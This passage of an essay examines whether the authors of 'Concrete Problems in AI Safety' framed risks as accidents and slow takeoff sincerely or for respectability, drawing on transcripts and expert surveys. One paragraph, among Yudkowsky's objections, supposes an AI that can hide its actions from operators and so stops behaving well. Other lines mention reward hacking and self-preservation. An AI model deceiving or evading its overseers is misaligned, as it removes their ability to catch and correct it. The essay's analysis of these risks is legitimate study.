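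The research agenda that accompanied the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, was less mild than the letter itself. It began with short-term topics such as jobs, law and computer security, then returned to verification, security and control for the long term, when systems might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The long-term section listed the possibility of an intelligence explosion as a subject for research. Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, later wrote that the conference was meant to get people to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start at once. That is strategic framing, but the organisers did it mainly by putting the agreeable material first.

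The most revealing comparison is with *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay that Steinhardt (2015), a co-author of the 2016 paper, wrote mainly for other AI researchers. He was then a doctoral student at Stanford. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) records that he was also a science advisor to the funder, which was looking into the risks of advanced AI.

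Steinhardt first argued that AI deserved as much care as other engineering, such as bridge-building, and that machine learning fell short of even this standard. One program for finding names in text was 92% accurate on one collection and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He then argued, tentatively, that AI also needed precautions beyond those of ordinary engineering. Here he counted only dangers that could materially affect a large share of the world's population, such as a highly capable AI that gains a great deal of power and pursues too narrow a goal. He doubted that humanity would keep control of its future without specific measures once AI outperformed people at everything, though he did not expect AI to reach that point soon.

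Steinhardt also gave reasons why AI might be harder to control than a bridge. A system that learns a false fact will make bad predictions, which may reveal the error, but it might never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. And because an AI would learn from experience and probably think faster than people, "its capabilities may change rapidly, ruling out the usual process of trial-and-error". This is close to the central argument for worrying about a fast takeoff. Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, made it to the same audience a year before that paper, and combined it with fairly long timelines.

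Much of the section on ordinary engineering in Steinhardt's essay has a counterpart in the 2016 paper, but his remark about rapid change does not. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that informal posts by Steinhardt and Christiano had inspired parts of the paper, but a researcher who read only the paper would have missed Steinhardt's reason for thinking that trial and error might fail.

### The contrast with MIRI

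MIRI addressed many of the same technical problems but was explicit about superintelligence, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein named in the title of its 2014 technical agenda. Steinhardt described the agenda as concentrating on aligning AI in simplified settings, such as one with unlimited computing power, in the hope of extending the results to realistic systems later. *Concrete Problems* instead started from existing systems, in the hope that the results would extend to powerful ones.

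In 2016 MIRI researchers added a second agenda, on machine learning. They required any solution to work on systems much more capable than those of the time, which ruled out methods that depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. By that standard, many experiments on cleaning robots would have little value, because the robot behaves well only while it is too limited to misbehave. This disagreement over research was independent of what sounded respectable, and it gave each group a reason to write as it did.

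MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is the transcript of a talk its executive director gave at Google. He too used homely examples, first a machine whose task is to fill a cauldron and then the design of a button that suspends it. Like the vase example, the cauldron example shows a simple task going wrong because the designer left something out. But he openly described the subject as smarter-than-human AI, even at the company where three of the *Concrete Problems* authors worked. So not everyone who addressed a technical audience adopted the accident framing. MIRI may have had less to lose, since researchers already associated it with superintelligence.

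A cautious paper could also have mentioned the larger worry briefly. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a set of tiny simulated worlds for testing several of the same safety problems. They said in one sentence that they had chosen the problems with very powerful agents in mind, including artificial general intelligence, and this did not make the experiments any less respectable.

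### Criticism from two directions

Some critics thought *Concrete Problems* was still too speculative. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with failures of real products. Both worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York centre that studies the social effects of AI.

Their main example was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software did not identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. This resembles a textbook problem in which nobody is supervising a system as it learns. But Uber's managers had a way to review what its drivers did and rarely used it. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Similarly, in a fatal Tesla crash in May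 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

Raji and Dobbe also objected to the assumption that designers mean well and that harm comes only from mistakes. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, then faced a class action over the exposure of private information. Poorly paid workers label the data that many systems learn from. These harms come from companies' choices, and a better objective function wouldn't remove them. Raji and Dobbe wanted safety researchers to start from real cases and give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

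The criticism is right about the paper's emphasis but a little unfair in its details, since the Uber crash came after the paper, and Amodei and colleagues did discuss a few real systems, such as speech recognisers. If they had only wanted to please people who worried about present-day harm, they could have filled the paper with failures of deployed systems. They chose a fictional robot and problems that Olah called minor, which suggests they were thinking mainly about future systems.

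David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who had given detailed feedback on the 2016 paper, criticized the framing from the opposite side in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). His concern was existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He thought "accident" suggested a harm nobody could have foreseen, which excused the people who built the system, and "misuse" suggested a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expected most of the danger to be structural, like climate change, with companies competing, cutting corners and accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

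Several readers disputed what the word "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, cited the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident, which assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes said he needed a word like "accident" because newcomers kept assuming he meant deliberate killing, even after he repeatedly denied it. Rob Bensinger thought the real problem was that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how ordinary listeners understand the word.

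Krueger's criticism applies only partly to *Concrete Problems*. The paper's definition of an accident includes carelessness, and Krueger thought the distinction between accident and misuse had probably been a useful simplification there. His broader worry was that people who hear nothing about structural causes will think AI risk is either science fiction or "boring old robustness problems". If he was right, the accident framing can avoid ridicule and still fail to alarm people, because they hear a familiar technical problem.

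Krueger and his counterparts at AI Now wanted researchers to look at very different harms, but they agreed that organisations cause many of the failures that engineers describe as design errors. They argued that the accident framing misleads people mainly about who is responsible, and neither criticism concerned takeoff speed.

### What can be inferred about motive

The clearest written case for the accident framing as a strategy is a 2017 proposal by Lee Sharkey, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*. He urged advocates to say "AI accidents" more often and "AI risk" less. Sceptics could then agree on preventing small accidents without first agreeing about extinction, and newcomers would be less likely to think of evil robots. He placed self-driving car crashes and a paper-clip maximiser on one scale, so that an advocate could lead a listener from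 one to the other in believable steps. The scale orders accidents by size, not by when they will happen, though a listener might assume that the small ones come first.

One reader objected that researchers might endorse accident prevention while thinking of self-driving cars, and that advocates would then claim their support for a much stranger programme. Another thought the word "accident" suggested a single mishap in a system that otherwise works, when the fear was of systems that do harm by working as specified.

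Sharkey's 2017 proposal shows that someone recommended the accident framing for its effect on audiences, but it can't explain why other people used that framing in a paper published the year before. He also complained that advocates used it too rarely, so it was hardly the movement's standard language at the time. The term later spread to the most alarming part of the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* uses "AI accidents" to mean the long-term case, so the phrase alone doesn't show that a speaker is avoiding the subject of catastrophe.

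*Concrete Problems* said openly that it was leaving out extreme scenarios and gave imprecision as the reason. Someone who privately feared ridicule could have given the same reason, but an earlier record makes it more credible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who later led that organisation, told MIRI's staff that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's bad strategy. At least two of the paper's six authors therefore had doubts about MIRI well before they wrote for a wide audience of machine-learning researchers. However, a strategy can seem bad because it puts researchers off, so these doubts don't rule out a concern for respectability.

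The hardest omission to explain is Steinhardt's warning about rapid change, and the published text can't show why it was left out. He may have changed his mind within the year, or his five co-authors may not have shared his view. They may have thought that a paper built around experiments had no place for a claim nobody could test, or they may have worried that readers would stop taking them seriously.

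## What participants said about their reasons

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't reveal what its authors privately thought about extreme scenarios, but some of them discussed their reasons elsewhere. In August 2016, two months after the paper came out, Amodei talked about it with Seth Baum on Conn's podcast.

Besides brittle speech recognisers, he had worried about failures such as Google's photo software labelling people of colour as gorillas, partly because most of the faces in its training data were white. He had since become interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and observing the results. Such systems were starting to control physical things, so their mistakes could do more damage. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he thought researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, focus on systems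 that people were building or would build within a few years.

Amodei said the extreme scenarios might arise eventually and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. He thought problems like reward hacking would lead to Bostrom's scenarios if they occurred in a system more powerful than people. He called his difference with the people who worried about those scenarios "more tactical". He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher guesses at a fault, tests for it, finds the guess partly right and tries again.

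He also said the paper was received better than he had expected. The press ran headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns" and treated the authors as serious engineers rather than people warning about Terminators. Even Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought many of Etzioni's doubts had come from vagueness, which made it hard to see how anyone could work on the problem.

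The remarks about feedback loops fit a research motive best, because they would be good reasons to study present-day systems even if nobody cared how the work sounded. Amodei also held to them with a different kind of listener, the blogger jefftk, who interviewed him for a project on superintelligence risk. In that interview, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei said that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems and can proceed like any other work in machine learning.

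Amodei's pleasure at the press coverage fits a reputational motive better, particularly because he contrasted the headlines he got with "alarmist" ones. But he said the praise surprised him, and people enjoy praise they didn't plan for. The comment about Etzioni fits both motives, because a concrete problem is easier to study and also easier to respect. The word "tactical" also fits both, since it could refer to tactics for making discoveries or for winning people over. Amodei explained it by talking about experiments, which favours the first meaning.

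### Three tests of sincerity

An author who picked a framing because it seemed respectable would be unlikely to say so while promoting the paper. Three tests can help check what participants said about themselves.

Three tests can help show whether outreach shaped the views people expressed. The first is whether they held the view before the outreach. If they did, outreach can't have created it, though it may have strengthened it. The second is whether they said the same things in private as in public. Someone who predicts a fast takeoff among friends and gradual progress at conferences is adjusting the message. If the two match, the person is probably sincere, but people who have already talked themselves into a view would pass this test too. The last is whether holding the view lost them money, friends or standing. If it did, they are more likely to be sincere, whereas holding a view that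 pleases every audience reveals little.

### The 2013 meeting

The best record for the first two tests comes from a meeting on 27 October 2013, more than two and a half years before *Concrete Problems*. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, joined Steinhardt and Karnofsky in an argument with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript, partly to protect privacy, and published a summary of the disagreements once every participant was happy with it. But everyone in the room took the idea of dangerous superintelligence seriously enough to spend hours on it, so nobody needed to avoid the subject to seem respectable.

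In the transcript, which Open Philanthropy also hosts, Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. It passes thousands of tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei objected that this AI had a "very brittle model of the world". Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal. Amodei then suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would get basic facts about the world wrong first, and so would never become a threat.

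Amodei was already thinking about brittleness in 2013, when he had no machine-learning audience to please. Karnofsky wanted to leave the hard philosophical problems until better AI existed to experiment on. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Steinhardt doubted that engineers had to build safety in from the beginning, because he thought more safety research would allow them to add it later. These views support the claim that their preference for practical research came before the outreach.

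There is less evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters before the superintelligent one. He didn't expect this, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after a self-improving AI went "foom", his word for an intelligence explosion. In response, Amodei asked how an AI's model of the world might fail, and neither he nor Steinhardt offered a rival forecast at that point. Amodei also said he had proposed the theory that everyone would take the danger seriously once people agreed AI was imminent. That theory depends on some warning time, which fits a slow takeoff better than a fast one.

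According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt thought that AI below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI. This view removes one route to an early intelligence explosion, but it also conflicts with the usual account of a slow takeoff, in which weaker systems speed up research for years before stronger ones arrive.

The meeting also gives some reason to doubt that these men were motivated by fear of ridicule. Karnofsky wanted to convince machine-learning researchers that AI was a real danger, and he and Amodei thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety. Amodei pointed out that NASA took the risk of asteroid strikes seriously. He also believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once withheld money from synthetic biology because of safety concerns. He would have been surprised if the whole field of AI could not accept that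 a powerful AI might want nothing but paper clips. Only Yudkowsky expected resistance. The others may have become more pessimistic over the next few years, but in 2013 they do not seem to have thought they had to disguise the subject.

However, the transcript also makes Amodei's 2016 account look incomplete. On the podcast he traced his interest in AI safety to faults he had noticed while working on machine learning in industry, and said he had been aware of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work for a while. But he had argued with Yudkowsky in person about how superintelligence might end the world when he was a biophysicist. The 2016 account isn't exactly false, since he may have meant his interest in safety as a research topic. Still, it suggests that his interest began with small faults and widened from there, when he had been interested in the extreme case all along. This makes the speech-recogniser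 story much weaker as evidence that ordinary faults came first. Pressure to seem respectable would encourage this kind of simplification, although people shorten their life stories on podcasts for many reasons.

### Steinhardt's advice

The clearest private statement of strategy is in *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014), which discusses why MIRI had trouble interesting academics. Steinhardt said that if he were making the case for AI safety, he would talk about the harm that badly engineered systems do, then say that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems and that someone needs to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. He described this accident framing nearly two and a half years before the paper he co-wrote and about three years before Sharkey's proposal.

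Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and agreed that most researchers would find it more compelling than an argument about self-improving superintelligence. In the paraphrased record, Steinhardt replied, "Yeah, that's the shift in framing I'd recommend."

This shows that at least one *Concrete Problems* author, Steinhardt, had thought about the accident framing as a way to persuade researchers. But he was not proposing to hide his own opinions. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, and he told Muehlhauser that he didn't believe everything MIRI did about self-improving AI but still thought the problem was "really important". If MIRI had followed his advice, it would have been leaving out things it believed. Even if they worked out the wording together, Steinhardt was mostly saying what he thought when he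 used it.

He also had research reasons. He said academics work on what they can evaluate, so they would respond to a clear next problem if it came with a way to measure progress. He thought it best to turn a very hard problem into a series of increasingly difficult ones, starting with problems in existing systems and ending with problems in systems a few decades away. He admitted that work on the easy problems might be completely different in kind from work on the hard ones. Muehlhauser thought this was likely, because a self-improving AI may be too capable for anyone to repeatedly test it, turn it off and adjust it.

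Steinhardt asked him what made the two cases so different, and after hearing this answer still preferred to start with the easier problems. Yet the following year, Steinhardt's essay for AI researchers warned that rapid changes in ability might rule out trial and error. He was at least as alarming in public in 2015 as he had been in private in 2014, which is the reverse of what the suspicion about respectability would predict. He also already knew the argument when *Concrete Problems* left it out.

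Muehlhauser reported that some people disliked the softer "trustworthy programs" framing because they expected it to produce research of almost no value. MIRI's workshops had made him similarly worried that researchers who treated MIRI's problems as interesting puzzles, without asking how an AI would use the answer, could work all day on something closely related and still produce nothing useful. He already saw that academics might accept the framing and then work on the wrong things.

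In an edited email exchange from early 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed the complaint that GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky helped to run, was evasive about the value of the far future. Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous", but said that in his own case this was not "for PR purposes". He said he had found it hard to express his views in the terms his questioners used. This is weak evidence, because people accused of spin usually deny it, and it concerns the far future in general, not takeoff. But his explanation is plausible, since people are often vague about things they haven't made up their minds about.

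### Christiano's case for gradual progress

The best argument for sincerity is that Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems*, defended gradual progress openly and in detail. His main essay on it, "Takeoff speeds", dates from 24 February 2018, twenty months after the 2016 paper. He may have held the view before he published the essay, so the date doesn't show whether the belief or the outreach came first. He had certainly had the chance to hear the opposing case, since Muehlhauser described him in the 2013 transcript as developing mathematical work that had started at a MIRI workshop.

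"Takeoff speeds" rests on the idea that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one. If the later system could transform the economy, the earlier one should already be transforming much of it. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. The obvious counterexample is human evolution, since humans came to dominate the planet while chimpanzees, with fairly similar brains, did not. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans powerful, but AI companies are trying to make useful systems at every stage, so their progress should be smoother.

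Christiano went further in a September 2021 discussion, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published as a transcript. He expected AI's contribution in any field to grow steadily until it matched the human contribution. He estimated the speed of takeoff by how long AI would then take to become twice as useful, which he thought was about a year, not weeks. If AI improves smoothly, it should overtake human researchers when it is improving about as fast as they can improve it. He saw no reason why it would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

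This view still leads to an intelligence explosion. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast. It might double the speed again in another six months, then in three, and so on. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, the waits would add up to:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Taken literally, the forecast implies that research would become infinitely fast within a year of AI first doubling its speed. Shortages of chips or electricity would presumably prevent this, but someone trying to reassure cautious academics would be unlikely to invent such a forecast.

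The best recent example of a sudden jump was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was far better than earlier programs. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became transformative, leaving few easy gains for one company to find. But he thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

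Other people supported the gradual view with different arguments. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion later that month with several others, including the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman expected AI to speed up its own development, possibly to an extreme degree, but he objected to adding a huge leap in algorithms, with no weaker predecessors, at the same moment. He called this a "separate, additional miracle" because such leaps are rare in computer science. Cotra compared AI with aviation. After the Wright brothers' first flight, it took decades of further investment to change how people travelled. On Christiano's view, she said, the equivalent of that flight had already happened for AI.

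None of these arguments appeals to what academics would tolerate. The gradual view also didn't require optimism, since Cotra remarked that Shulman thought doom more likely than Christiano did. People can still use good arguments to defend a belief they first found attractive for other reasons, but the fact that Christiano's conclusion was more respectable than Yudkowsky's isn't enough evidence that he did so.

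### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky read "Takeoff speeds" in front of other participants and criticised it as he went. He first objected to its description of a slow takeoff as one in which AI affects the world earlier. The effects do come earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but Yudkowsky pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those large effects to come later in calendar time than he did. He called the phrasing "disingenuous" and thought it failed to capture what its opponents believed.

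Yudkowsky's main objection was that a small change in a technology can greatly change its effects. In a nuclear reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the number falls to about one 22,000th of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000 times. The equipment would look almost the same in both cases. He thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, possibly within a month or even an hour of being mediocre at improving itself.

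As an AI's abilities gradually improve, it can also cross a threshold where its incentives change. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions should expect its operators to catch any misbehavior, so it behaves well. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason to behave well, and its operators see nothing wrong until it is too late.

He also asked for examples of the pattern Christiano expected. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. He thought Christiano had dismissed the contrast between chimpanzees and humans too easily, since it proves that a modest change to a brain can produce abilities in many new areas at once. He objected that "Takeoff speeds" assumed smooth progress was the default, then showed only that each argument for fast takeoff might be wrong. Someone could write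 the opposite essay, with fast takeoff as the default, and it would look just as strong.

One of Yudkowsky's complaints was about respectability. He said readers found essays like Christiano's comforting, and that their abstract language was convincing because it sounded like research papers and "other things you were supposed to believe". This could be true even if Christiano was completely sincere, since an honest argument may spread for bad reasons. But Yudkowsky gave no evidence about why readers agreed, and he had lost this argument with many of them before. He admitted he was now too tired to argue calmly.

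Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's own views had predicted the previous five years badly, and he offered to bet on the next few. According to Christiano and colleagues, the two struggled to find terms because each thought his theory fitted the ordinary world and would predict much the same things in the short run. Christiano did say he would be surprised if, in a few years, a single clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. He conceded that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been worth about 100 times as much computing power on one translation test and 10 times on another. He didn't expect more gains of that size, but Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky said that investments of more than $50 billion in a single AI model would make the world look a little more like the one Christiano described.

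Christiano's offers to bet are some evidence that he was willing to lose something if he was wrong. He also disagreed publicly and at length with one of the founders of his own field. That had a real downside for him, though his view was popular with many other people in AI safety and probably did him no harm with academics. The downside was even smaller for Amodei, who said that the press, machine-learning researchers and people worried about long-term risk had all liked *Concrete Problems*. Judging by what each man stood to lose, there is modest evidence that Christiano was sincere and little evidence either way about Amodei.

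### Researchers who say that change will be gradual

Muehlhauser raised the same suspicion with Steinhardt in 2014 about the people advocates were trying to reach. He often met AI scientists who thought human-level AI was feasible within fifty years and would transform the world, but who wrote as if making it safe would be fairly straightforward. He couldn't tell whether they believed this or were saying what was best for their funding and status. He and Steinhardt considered that the scientists might be underestimating the difficulty, as people do with most projects, might not be used to thinking about how things go wrong, or might not want to believe that their own work could do harm.

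In 2022 Rob Bensinger was more confident that respectability was involved. He thought machine-learning researchers felt pressure both to play up AI, so that their work would seem important, and to play it down, so that they would seem serious. He listed ways they dealt with this. Some kept quiet about the future, said a scientist's job was to do research and not to think about what came next, or called it irresponsible even to raise the subject. Some turned every such conversation into an argument about whether "AGI" was the right word. Others spoke only vaguely of AI's long-term effects and stuck to normal goals that doctors already pursue, like curing cancer. Others put the large effects off to an unspecified "someday". Some said the effects would come gradually, over many years, since this wasn't science fiction.

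By this account, many researchers did not reach the gradual view by argument. Bensinger said they rarely stated it, and that it was a background assumption that sounded sane. His evidence was his own impression of the field, and he worked for MIRI, whose best-known researcher was the leading critic of slow takeoff. Much of the behaviour he listed also has innocent explanations. Steinhardt had defended it in 2014, arguing that even the best forecasters had been terrible at predicting distant technology, and that an academic's daily work is much the same whether human-level AI is 30 years away or 100. One of Bensinger's readers, who worked at a large technology company, said colleagues found it so hard to get machine learning to do anything useful that they couldn't imagine it improving itself. Another pointed to the AI winters, periods of disappointment that had made researchers wary of grand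 promises. That explanation does involve respectability, but researchers had learned this caution from their field's own mistakes.

Bensinger made a stronger point about a misunderstanding over the term "soft takeoff", another name for slow takeoff. He thought Christiano's version could mean a world that was "apocalyptically crazy" in about thirty years. He said people outside effective altruism usually imagined something like *The Jetsons*, the cartoon about an ordinary family with robots and flying cars. They expected human-level AI to take another 50 to 250 years, and AI far beyond human ability to take 50 to 250 years more. An advocate and such a listener could therefore honestly agree that takeoff will be slow, even though their forecasts differed by centuries.

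## Surveys and message tests of what audiences found outlandish

The suspicion about respectability assumes that machine-learning researchers found a sudden intelligence explosion outlandish and gradual change reasonable. Bensinger and Muehlhauser got that impression largely from conversations, in which people are careful about what they say. Anonymous surveys are a better check because respondents don't risk their reputations by answering. Message tests, in which people read texts about AI risk and then answer questions, can show whether milder texts work better.

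### Early polls

In a much-cited survey in 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 answered. Many of the respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI. They were asked how likely it was that, once human-level AI existed, AI far better than people would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Among 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. So even a group with many people friendly to the idea of superintelligence mostly doubted that it would quickly follow human-level AI.

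Oren Etzioni, who had praised *Concrete Problems* that summer, thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In September 2016 he published his own poll under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are established researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

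The poll doesn't support that headline, because Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the best-known academics warning about superintelligence. The poll doesn't measure takeoff speed either, because Etzioni asked only for a date.

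### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys of people who recently published at leading machine-learning venues. Its takeoff questions start from "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, respondents rate how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The survey's version of the argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years.

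Other respondents estimate the chance that progress will speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. A third group estimates the chance that AI will be vastly better than people at all professions within the same periods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that the median answers hardly changed between rounds.

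| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Speed-up within 2 years | Speed-up within 30 years | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher therefore expected AI to cause explosive progress eventually, but doubted it would happen soon after machines matched people. This supports the premise that a gradual story would have sounded more reasonable to this audience. But a 10% or 20% chance is well above what most people would give an idea they found absurd.

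The median answer on the explosion argument was "about even chance" in every round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 29% of 299 respondents thought the argument likely to be correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely, including 23% who gave it no more than one chance in five. The margin of error is about six points, so the results don't show whether most researchers thought the argument unlikely.

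None of these questions describes a fast takeoff exactly, since the shortest period in the survey is two years. At least half of the respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance or less of arriving within that period, so at least half must have thought a fast takeoff from its starting point very unlikely. However, on Christiano's view, weaker systems would already have sped up research before the period began, so someone who believed in slow takeoff could still give a high probability on the two-year question.

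The researchers were much more receptive to an argument that doesn't mention speed. AI Impacts also showed them a passage by Russell, who compares advanced AI to the genie in the lamp, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 86% called this at least a moderately important problem, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. The comparison with the explosion argument is loose, because AI Impacts asked about importance for Russell's problem and likelihood for the explosion argument. Still, Russell describes the main accident that the accident framing warns about. He also writes that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, so alarming claims didn't always put these researchers off.

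Although respondents agreed with Russell about the problem, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. This fits Ng's Mars comparison, which was also about timing.

The share of respondents who thought society should give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT, and the median answers on explosive progress stayed nearly the same. This is what one would expect if outreach about accidents had worked, because such outreach could win support for safety without convincing anyone of a fast takeoff. But AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and only 167 people answered the question in 2016, so the surveys can't show how much of the change was due to outreach.

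AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. Researchers still disagreed about what to do. Faster progress would have made 34% of them most hopeful, and slower progress another 34%.

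All of these numbers depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents asked to give a year for a set probability put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a set year put it at 34. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents' forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. The much smaller differences between the answers on takeoff could easily come from wording too.

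Low response rates are another reason for caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues looked for evidence that their respondents were unusual and found little. Only 10.3% had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so few can have been campaigners, but many must have given a number for something they had rarely considered.

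### Private doubts and public silence

Serious worry was common among the researchers surveyed, though few of them campaigned about it. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the participants to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

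If those 671 people were typical, at least 13% of researchers both worried about catastrophe and believed that worried people mostly misunderstood the field, since 58% and 55% add up to 113%. Some were probably thinking of newspaper readers rather than their colleagues. But a researcher who considered speaking up had good reason to fear that colleagues would suspect them of being confused.

An opinion can be common and still put the reputation of anyone who voices it at risk. Suppose a department of 100 people matches the 2023 survey, so that 29 of them think the explosion argument is likely to be correct. If each will say so only after hearing five colleagues say it, none of them will speak, and a new student will conclude that nobody there believes it. If five of the 29 stop caring about their reputations, the other 24 will speak as well. Open support would rise from zero to 29% without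 anyone changing their mind. Social psychologists call the silent state pluralistic ignorance, in which people who hide the same opinion misjudge what the others think.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of these, 36% thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and some guesses were far off. For example, they greatly overestimated how many people in the field believed that larger models would solve its practical problems.

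However, some of the silence may reflect a lack of interest. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number on a survey and seldom think about it again. Colleagues couldn't tell that researcher's silence from that of someone hiding a belief.

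There is more direct testimony about the risks of speaking. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger recalled that until recently most academics considered alignment research "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". These remarks concern the AI safety community as a whole, so an academic might have avoided the subject because of who else discussed it.

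A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while telling people privately that they are afraid. His claim fits the suspicion that people hide their fears in public to seem respectable, but it comes from one person who was leaving in protest and who named no executives. He was also describing how executives talked about danger, not about speed.

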